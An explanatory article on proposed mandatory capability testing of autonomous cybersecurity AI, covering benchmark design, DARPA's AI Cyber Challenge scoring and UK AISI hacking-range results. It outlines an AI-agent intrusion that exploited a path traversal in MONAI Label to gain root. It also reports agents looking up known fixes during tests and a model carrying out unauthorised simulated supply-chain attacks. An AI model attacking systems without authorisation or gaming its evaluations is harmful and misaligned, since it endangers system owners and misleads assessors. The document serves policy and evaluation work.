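# Mandatory capability testing of autonomous cybersecurity AI

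## What is tested, and what a testing requirement must specify

Mandatory capability testing of autonomous cybersecurity AI is a proposed legal duty to measure how well an AI system can find, exploit or repair software flaws largely by itself before anyone deploys it. An autonomous cybersecurity system is an AI model together with the software and tools that let it do such work, or block attacks, with little human direction. Attackers use these systems to break in, and companies use them to find their own weaknesses first. Governments have addressed the issue through means including a public contest, a state testing institute, product law, export controls and voluntary tests. They have not agreed on what a test should measure, who should run it, or what should happen to a system found to be too capable.

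### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the working code or series of steps that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know it exists.

MONAI Label, a free server program that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models, had such a flaw. Users who uploaded an image also supplied a file name. The program added that name to the path of its storage folder and wrote the file without checking that the resulting path was still inside the folder. A crafted name could therefore put a file elsewhere on the machine, a weakness called path traversal. The program also required no login by default, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could attempt this.

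AI agents found this flaw in September 2026 without anyone pointing them to it. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports Amazon's reconstruction of the attack. An attacker, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and the single goal of gaining shell access, the ability to run commands on a machine. Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without success, and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server, none of which worked. On the server with MONAI Label, they went from mapping the program to writing files in about 11 minutes.

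The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the agents needed a separate session to get from writing a file to controlling the machine. They planted a file that the programming language Python runs automatically at startup, then triggered a training feature that started a new Python process. That process loaded the file and opened a connection back to the attacker with root privileges, the highest on the machine.

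Repair went more slowly. The program's maintainers corrected the source code on 19 October to keep every upload inside the approved folders, but on 21 November users still had no corrected version to install. Two days later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies until 26 November to patch the flaw. By 25 November, Bailey (2026), in *CVE-2026-133968 AI Agent Zero-Day, Drupal, Rackspace*, reported that version 0.8.6 fixed it. More than ten weeks had passed between the first exploit and a patch that users could install, and every university or hospital running the program still had to install it.

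An autonomous system can act at any point in this sequence. It can search a program for flaws, build an exploit, write a patch, test and install the patch, or block suspicious traffic while no patch exists. Attackers and defenders do the same work when they search for flaws. The attackers ran their agents on Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing, the hacking that companies pay for to test their own defences. In October, Google announced that one of its models had found a critical flaw in a product that hospitals use worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). An attacker could have used the same finding to begin an intrusion. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a paper from February 2026, treats attacking skill as something defenders need to build and measure.

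Once a system has found a flaw, exploiting it and repairing it are different tasks. An attacker needs only one route that works once, while a repairer has to close every route through the flaw without breaking the rest of the program, which takes some knowledge of what the program is for. A system's success at breaking in is therefore weak evidence that its repairs are trustworthy.

### The model and the system around it

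The system that broke into the university was a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Changing the scaffold can change a test result even when the model stays the same. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, ran one model twice on the same 112 historical bugs, adding instructions for building and testing each program in one of the runs. With the instructions, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 72% to 92% on the 25 bugs in C or C++ programs. That is a difference of five bugs with one run per condition, so its exact size means little, and the results for two other programming languages barely changed. The improvement still makes sense, because C and C++ projects each have their own way of building, and an agent needs to build a program to check its repair.

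The same researchers found that each command in a commercial coding agent stalled for about two minutes because a hidden safety check called a second model that their test set-up did not support. Anyone who saw only the scores would have mistaken this for a lack of skill in the model.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, often through better tools, clearer instructions and more computing time. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, saw gains of up to 59% in simulated attacks when it let models process ten times as much text. *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, concludes that a score is incomplete unless the tester also names the scaffold. However, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a large experiment by Gringras on safety benchmarks, in which scaffolds made little difference once the question format stayed constant.

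Testing is difficult to legislate because a model and the product built on it often belong to different companies. A regulator's test of the model alone does not cover what another company later builds around it, and a low score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard.

### Capability, safeguards and the product's own security

People use "security testing" for three different exercises. A capability evaluation measures the most a system can do. A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring keep users from using that ability to cause harm. A test of the product's own security checks whether an outsider can break into the system or take it over.

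The attackers' installation of Cairn shows that one system can perform very differently on these tests. Its agents found a zero-day, but its control panel was exposed to the internet without a password, which let Amazon read the full history of prompts and results. The installation would have scored highly on a capability evaluation and failed a product security test within minutes. A safeguard test would have checked whether the underlying model declined to attack a university that had not given permission.

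Confusing capability with safeguards does the most damage. A model tested with its refusals switched on may decline to hack a server, score near zero, and look harmless. But an attacker who gets around the refusals can use the model's full capability, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and trains the refusals away. Developers often address this by testing at three stages, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They test before adding safeguards to find the model's maximum capability, after adding them to see how much they help, and again close to deployment because late training can add capability.

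### What the four common tests can show

Most capability tests put an agent in a sealed environment with a vulnerable target. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that testers set the difficulty partly by how much they tell the agent. An agent that receives a description of the flaw has an easier task than one that receives only the code.

In capture-the-flag puzzles, or CTFs, which come from hacking competitions, the agent must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. This makes grading automatic and lets testers raise the difficulty step by step. But unlike a real intruder, the agent knows that there is a flag to find, and its training data may include published solutions. CTF results also go out of date quickly. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive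 cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer AI agents solved each of the same challenges in under an hour. Once every strong model solves a puzzle set, testers can no longer use it to tell those models apart.

A second family of tests uses known flaws. The agent receives an old, vulnerable version of a real program and must reproduce the attack or write the repair. Testers can repeat the exercise exactly on real code, but the answers are already public. Le and colleagues watched one agent look up the official fix on the web and another find a near-identical fix in the project's history. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchBench* that on average 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the ones human developers had written. Two competent programmers may add the same check in the same place, so the resemblance doesn't prove that an agent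 remembered the fix, but it makes a high score hard to interpret.

Repairs are usually graded by checking whether the input that crashed the program still crashes it, but a repair can pass this check and fail stricter ones. The three best agents in the study by Shen and colleagues passed the usual check more than 97% of the time. Their rate fell to between 75% and 82% when tested with additional crashing inputs, and to roughly half when the repair also had to preserve the program's normal behaviour. The researchers deliberately picked flaws whose cause lies away from the point of the crash, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary flaws. Le and colleagues found a similar gap on a different set of bugs, where the newest model they tried stopped the crash in 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' own tests in 61%.

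In one of their examples, a PHP function that produces lists of values crashed on a certain mixture of inputs. The maintainers corrected the faulty logic. A cruder patch raises an error whenever the inputs look unusual, which stops the crash but also rejects valid inputs. Both patches pass the tests that existed before the fix.

Testers can also have an agent search current software for new flaws. Because no answers have been published, the agent cannot succeed by recalling them. But the results are hard to compare, the evaluation company Irregular argues in *FrontierCyber*, its account of a benchmark it sells as a remedy. They depend on the choice of target, timing and luck, and once the finder discloses a flaw, nobody can use it again as a fresh test. Finding a flaw also does not show that an attack would work, because the faulty code may never run in the owners' configuration of the software.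 Irregular therefore fixes the target system, the goal and the agent's starting position but leaves the route open. Even then, the company warns against comparing one model's run in June with another's in September, since the target may have become easier in between.

Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks built for practising or testing attack and defence. The agent must discover exposed services, gain a foothold, collect information inside and spread from machine to machine, as an intruder would. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, argues that CTFs and known-flaw tests leave out this sequence. An agent may complete each step separately but fail to combine them, or it may recover from mistakes in ways that single-step tests don't reveal. Ranges are complex to build, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that they may contain no defenders. An agent that succeeds in an undefended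 range may still fail against a defended network, such as a bank's.

None of these tests gives a probability of harm. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, makes this point about the main benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to base decisions on evidence from several tests, but admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### The five elements of a requirement

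A statute that said only "developers shall test their systems" would settle very little. Any workable requirement has to specify five things:

1. Trigger: what brings a system under the duty, for example its size, its ability, its intended use or a change to its design.
2. Measurement: which abilities the test covers, with what scaffold and budget, and how testers grade the result.
3. Assessor: the body that carries out the evaluation or checks it, whether the developer, a private laboratory or a public institute.
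4. Consequence: what follows from the result, from a published report to a ban on release.
5. Legal force: whether anyone can compel the test and its consequence, and with what penalty.

The trigger for mandatory testing is usually a threshold of size or ability. A threshold on the computing power used in training is the easiest to check, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that more computing power does not always mean more risk. A threshold on ability is more closely tied to the danger, but it is circular, because someone must test the system to learn whether the duty to test applies. The Forum suggests using computing power as a first signal, then comparing the system with a reference model.

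Its member companies largely agree on two levels of ability that matter. An AI system reaches one if it can give significant help to people with little expertise who want to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can complete an attack from start to finish without a human. The word "significant" has no agreed meaning. A company can use its own judgement when applying its own policy, but under a law with penalties someone else would have to decide what counts as significant.

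Developers who test their own systems know them best but also have the most to lose from a bad result. Outside assessors have less at stake, but to measure a model's full ability they need it with its safeguards off, and developers restrict access to that version most tightly.

Whether a test is legally required does not determine its consequences. A compulsory test can result in only a filed report, and a voluntary one can lead a company to hold back a product.

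### A patching agent in a hospital

Suppose a company sells hospitals an agent that scans the network for vulnerable devices and installs patches by itself. There is real demand for such a product. According to company figures in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026), critical updates take an average of 491 days to reach hospital equipment, partly because clinical staff fear that an update will disrupt their work. The US health research agency ARPA-H has committed up to $43 million to ten teams working on automated defences. Its *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* describes one team's plan to automate how hospitals develop, test and deploy fixes.

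The agent could do harm by attacking. Its job requires access to hundreds of devices and the ability to look for ways into systems, and anyone who takes control of the agent gets both. It could also do harm without being hijacked. A scan that strays beyond the hospital's own network is an intrusion, and a rough probe can crash an old machine.

An autonomous cybersecurity AI could do harm by breaking what it repairs. A patch for MONAI Label that refused every upload would have stopped the September attack, but it would also have stopped the researchers' work. A similar repair to a scanner would delay treatment for a waiting patient.

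The agent could also fail to stop an intruder. If it blocks one way of exploiting a flaw and reports the flaw fixed, staff stop looking, which is why Le and colleagues call a superficial fix worse than none. Some devices also cannot practically be patched, and an agent that only patches would leave them exposed. For those devices, *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) recommends dividing the network into segments and monitoring the traffic between them.

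Authority to alter medical devices without human approval would be a better trigger for testing than training computation or hacking skill. A trigger based on computation would probably miss this vendor, which rents its model from someone else, and one based on hacking skill might miss it too, since an agent of modest skill can still install a bad patch on every ward. A change of model or scaffold should trigger testing again.

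No single score would be enough, because great skill at finding flaws makes an agent a better repairer but also a more dangerous weapon if it could be used to attack. Testing for the risk of attack requires a capability evaluation, a safeguard test and a check of the product's own security. Testing for bad repairs requires checking that the actual devices, or faithful copies of them, still function normally; one of the ARPA-H teams is building such "digital twins" for a whole hospital system. Testing for missed intruders requires a cyber range with a live attacker. Tools for testing defensive work are the least developed. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* notes that existing patching benchmarks include few checks of harmless everyday use.

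Choosing an assessor is difficult because the vendor does not have each hospital's particular mix of equipment, and the hospital seldom has staff to spare. A hospital can at least ask the questions that *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) recommends to buyers, such as whether the agent had internet access during its test and whether the score covers more than stopped crashes. An outside laboratory with copies of the devices could do better, but someone would have to pay for it.

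An agent that performs poorly on the test could be restricted instead of banned. It might propose patches for a technician to install, or work only on office computers until it passes. An outright ban would leave flaws open for as long as they are now. Hospitals differ most in how much they need the test to be required by law. A large hospital group can write a test into its purchase contract and refuse to pay without one. A small rural hospital has little bargaining power, so its patients would depend on a statute and on an authority able to keep an untested agent off the market.

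## DARPA's contest for systems that find and repair software flaws

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has already tested systems much like the hospital's patching agent. Its AI Cyber Challenge, co-sponsored by ARPA-H, ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants had to build a system that could search real programs for flaws, prove that the flaws existed and repair them, all without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024.

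An earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs on an artificial operating system. The new one used open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and the organisers favoured programs that hospitals and other critical services depend on.

### How the final worked

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the contest's database and the teams' code. Several of them were on the winning team, and others helped run the contest.

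The organisers prepared 63 flaws for 24 open-source programs, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Of these flaws, 40 were in C code and 23 in Java. The organisers based most of them on past flaws but wrote them anew so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, a system received a whole program to search. In the other 32, it received a recent change to a program and had to find the flaws the change had introduced.

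The scored round lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) barred teams from accessing their own systems once the round began. The systems could reach only the contest's servers, approved language models and the files needed to build the programs. Submissions made after a system overspent did not count.

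A system could earn points by submitting an input that reliably crashed the program, which proved that a flaw existed, or a patch that removed the flaw. It could also judge whether a bug report from the organisers was true, or link its own findings in a "bundle" to show, for example, which patch fixed which crash. Each program came with small entry points through which the systems fed in data, and a flaw counted only if data sent that way caused a crash, so proofs were easy to check automatically. But crashing a program falls far short of taking over a machine, so the results are little evidence of attacking ability, which AISI tests by other means.

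Patches went through more checks. The organisers applied each patch to the original code, rebuilt the program and ran functional tests to check that it still worked. After the deadline, they tested each patch against every crashing input that the teams or organisers had produced for the same flaw. A patch scored only if it stopped all of them. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, adds that people then checked the patches by hand.

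### One repair, scored

A crashing input was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Both values fell to half over the course of a task, according to a time factor:

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)

Suppose a task lasts 24 hours. A system submits a valid crashing input after 6 hours, when the factor is 0.875, and earns 1.75 points. It submits a correct patch after 12 hours, when the factor is 0.75, and earns 4.5 points. Linking the two correctly earns another 3.125 points, half their combined value, for a total of 9.375. If the link had been wrong, the system would have lost points for the bundle.

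DARPA then multiplied the total for each task by an accuracy figure, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

With three correct submissions and no wrong ones, the multiplier is 1 and the system keeps all 9.375 points. If it also submits three patches that fix nothing, half its submissions are wrong, so the multiplier falls to about 0.94, which lowers the score to 8.79. If it submits nine such patches instead of three, the score drops to 6.41.

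The penalty was mild until most of a system's output was wrong, because DARPA wanted to discourage guessing without making teams afraid to experiment. It was even more lenient towards patches that stopped a crash but failed the functional tests. These earned no points but did not lower the accuracy figure, because programmers routinely revise a patch after a failed test. This leniency is sensible for a draft that someone will review, but not for a patch that an agent installs on a hospital scanner by itself.

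### The results

DARPA announced the winners on 8 August 2025. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal, the figures were 37% and 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched.

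These totals are pooled across systems, and no single system matched them. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reported that its system found 28 flaws and patched 19.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the agency's figure of about $152 per task is the cost of any one success, whether a crashing input, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle, and not the cost of a repair specifically. All seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. This overstates what a single system would cost, because seven teams were working on the same flaws.

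Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits scored 219.4, and the last-placed team scored 9.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. One task based on Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crippled two strong systems halfway through. The last-placed system ran out of memory early and then produced only crashing inputs for a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them.

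The significance of failures like these would depend on what a regulator is testing for. A system that stops working when its disk fills up deserves a low mark if the test is meant to show whether a product can be trusted to protect a network. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same mark would be falsely reassuring, because the system's owner could fix the problem by installing a larger disk.

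The flaws varied in difficulty. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 on its own when the researchers tried it later. A system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. But language models helped six of the seven systems find between 7 and 16 flaws each that fuzzing missed, often by working out what kind of input a complicated file format required.

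### What a legal version would need

As a model for regulation, the contest tested systems thoroughly but had almost no legal force. Teams entered voluntarily, DARPA and its contractor Kudu Dynamics assessed their systems, and a poor result cost a team only the prize money. Finalists' only lasting obligation was to release their systems as open source, as *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes.

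A legally required test would need a continuing supply of secret material. DARPA disclosed none of the programs before the round, but it promised to publish the tasks afterwards, which makes them useless for testing any model trained since. An assessor would have to plant new flaws for every round. This is skilled work, and the original contest took two years and involved more than a hundred organisations. New flaws may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a system that passed one year might have failed the next. Running the same reference system on each new set would show how much the difficulty had changed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers enter their own baseline systems for comparison.

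A system could also cheat by comparing the test program with its public version to find the planted flaws. DARPA's rules banned this, and the organisers could check because they held every team's source code. A regulator testing a commercial product would need a right to inspect the product, or would have to cut off access to public code during the test, though the model might already have memorised that code.

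Checking that a patch breaks nothing takes the most work. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested two agents running a model from early 2025: Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and a minimal patching agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. They gave both the crashing input for each flaw and asked for a repair. Experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent. Among the more accurate of the contest's own systems, 16 to 21% of patches were wrong. One faulty patch was meant to fix a path traversal, the weakness that MONAI Label had, in a library that unpacks archives. The patch should only have checked where certain links pointed, but it rewrote them, so archives would no longer unpack as their creators intended.

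Model use in that experiment cost $120 for one agent and $222 for the other, and the expert review took one person a week per agent. Studies by Le and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues found that newer agents still write patches that stop a crash but fail stricter tests, so a legally required test would still need a person to read the patches for now. It would also lose one of the contest's best safeguards, because DARPA could try each patch against crashing inputs from seven rival systems, whereas an assessor with one vendor's product would have to run other tools to generate them.

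The third requirement is a measure of the harm from false alarms. The contest had a rudimentary one, in which systems judged 13 bug reports, five of them false. Team Atlanta's system accepted two of the false reports, and another team's system judged 10 of the 13 correctly. But points do not measure the burden on the person who has to investigate a false alarm.

The maintainers of curl have experienced that burden. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models so that they can find flaws in important software. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports through the project, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Under DARPA's formula, a system with that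 record would have lost only about 10% of its points, provided the remaining nine reports were accurate. Because of the large number of reports from all sources, curl has since begun accepting those of low or medium severity only in public, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*.

A better measure would be the hours of expert time a system uses for each real flaw it reports. It should account for exaggerated severity ratings and for duplicates, which DARPA did not penalize when they were valid crashing inputs. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

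### The systems since the final

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. By the time the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Wider use has been harder because the systems ran on rented clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while many open-source maintainers have one computer and no budget.

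General-purpose models have meanwhile become much better at finding software flaws. The best score on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). CyberGym does not measure repair. Human review had become Anthropic's bottleneck. By October its models had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000.

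GitHub and Microsoft faced the same problem in a pilot with six open-source projects. The companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports before sending anything to the maintainers (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. At the start of November 2026, it listed 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to a count Poireault took from the security company VulnCheck. Roughly 4% of the reported flaws had been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that over the previous two months, Anthropic's total of candidate flaws grew by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

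VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and is a harsh critic of the project, has the least flattering count available. Anthropic counts 629 flaws as "patched upstream", meaning that a patch appeared after the report was sent. By that count, maintainers have patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Some of the rest may not be flaws, since Anthropic warns that the 3,225 reports it sent straight to maintainers may include false positives. Cornelißen points out that the ledger also leaves out what partner companies repair in their own products. Some of those companies have been quick. Anthropic reported that, by May, the latest release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual number of patches.

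The gap is wide even on the more generous count. In DARPA's final, the systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, but a patch counted as soon as it passed the checks. Outside the contest, a maintainer has to confirm the flaw, read the patch, accept it and release a new version, and users have to install it. The ledger therefore reflects how slowly this whole process moves and cannot be used to judge how well an AI system writes repairs. Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that reproduces each flaw before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

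Slow repair is also becoming more dangerous. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Maintainers who miss the deadline may still be working on a repair when attackers can read about the flaw.

A law that tested only discovery would reward systems for lengthening this queue. DARPA learned at its semifinal that discovery and repair need separate treatment. A system had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could score, which put systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery at a disadvantage. DARPA dropped that condition for the final but still added all the points into one total. The team 42-b3yond-6ug finished sixth, with the second-best score for discovery and the second-worst for patches. Its low patch score was largely due to a bug in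 the software that submitted the patches. A hospital choosing a patching agent could not have learned either result from the ranking. An assessor could give the agent a set of known flaws and grade only its repairs, then let it search for flaws in other programs and grade only what it finds, with a separate pass mark for each.

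## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability

AISI, established in November 2023, tests how much of a full attack a model can carry out, from gaining initial access to a network to controlling all of it. By contrast, the systems in DARPA's contest only had to crash a program to prove that a flaw existed. AISI has no legal power to demand a model for testing.

### Access by agreement

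AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the goodwill of AI developers. Companies have a reason to cooperate, since AISI's pre-release tests have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. In 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It agreed to expand its research with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on tests of high-risk capabilities.

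These arrangements give AISI access to the version of a model that developers guard most closely, the one without the filters that normally block hacking requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute can switch off these filters because developers treat it as a trusted testing partner.

Developers still decide how much to share with AISI. When AISI studied the written reasoning that models produce while they work, it had to leave out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them. AISI tested two from Chinese developers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests.

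No fixed threshold triggers a test. AISI chose those two because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at its release.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

AISI's smaller tests are 96 capture-the-flag puzzles. They cover skills such as breaking into websites, defeating encryption and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* groups these 70 by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years, 19 a practitioner with three to ten, and eight an expert with more than ten. A model typically gets five attempts at each puzzle. Each attempt has a standard budget of 2.5 million tokens, the words and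 word fragments that a model reads and writes, and AISI raises this to 50 million for harder tests.

Puzzles test skills separately, so AISI also builds cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring its surroundings to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. One such attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at list prices. A second range, "Cooling Tower", adds operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery.

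### Results by model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved AISI's expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. No model had solved any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, another AISI test.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the range twice as often. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results with figures for the strongest closed models.

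| Model | Attempts that finished The Last Ones | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (tested just before its planned open-weight release) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
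| Strongest US closed models, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The later version of Mythos Preview was more capable than the earlier one. If a law required testing only when a company announced a new model, an assessor could clear the earlier version and never test the later one.

The first version of Mythos Preview did not finish the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that came before the industrial equipment, so its failure does not show that it was poor at attacking that equipment. The newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts.

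Kimi K3 finished the corporate range about three months after Mythos Preview, the first model to do so, but much less reliably. It did worse at writing exploits. On a public test of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average.

AISI published its most recent test of this kind in September 2026. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people will install. Nobody had authorised these attacks, so the test measured the model's inclination to break rules more than its skill. Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate the model's skill. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges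 on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How fast ability is growing

The best models of 2023 could manage apprentice-level tasks, and by 2025 models had begun to complete expert-level ones, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To measure this progress, AISI estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take an expert if the model completes tasks of that length 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

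In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR, a research non-profit, has found a similar rate for software tasks.

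Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the puzzles could no longer measure them properly. The suite has only six puzzles that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Both models beat the earlier trend, but AISI does not know whether they belong to a new, faster one.

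The rate also depends on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per puzzle than with 2.5 million. At the larger budget, the horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14. If a law restricted any model with a horizon above eight hours, the same model would pass or fail depending on the assessor's token budget. When the UK's minister for AI gave Parliament the figure in September, he said that task length had doubled every five months but did not mention the budget (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

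AISI tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and had fallen to four to seven months by July 2026. If a regulator restricted a closed model over its test results, defenders might have only half a year before anyone could download a similar one. AISI cautions that this gap describes models that followed the closed systems of late 2025 and early 2026. It is not a forecast of how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview.

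### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges have no security staff watching for intruders and none of the usual defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers also built in a route to the end, which a real network may not have. AISI therefore concludes from Mythos Preview's success only that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone has given it access.

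An agent in The Last Ones starts with the break-in already done, which matters for any legal threshold. Developers commonly treat the ability to complete an attack from start to finish without a human as a warning level. Finishing the range shows that an agent can do most of an attack, but an assessor would need a separate test of whether it can break in.

When GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of a range, AISI could not tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. A regulator should want to know which, because a better scaffold might fix a planning problem within weeks.

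AISI says that undefended ranges will soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and it plans to add monitoring and live incident response. Passing a test with these defences should be more informative, but the results will be harder to compare with earlier ones unless AISI also keeps running the old ranges.

### What ten attempts can prove

Suppose a law banned the general release of any model that could take over a network like the one in The Last Ones, and an assessor watched a model fail ten times. The model might still be fairly good at it. If *p* is its true chance of success on each attempt, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible:

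(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task may still have a success rate of about one in four, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. With 60 failures and no successes, the bound falls to about 5%.

Even 5% may be too high, because an attacker can try more than once. Someone who attacks 50 similar networks, with a 5% chance of success each time, has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of breaking into at least one. At $85 per attempt, 50 attempts would cost $4,250.

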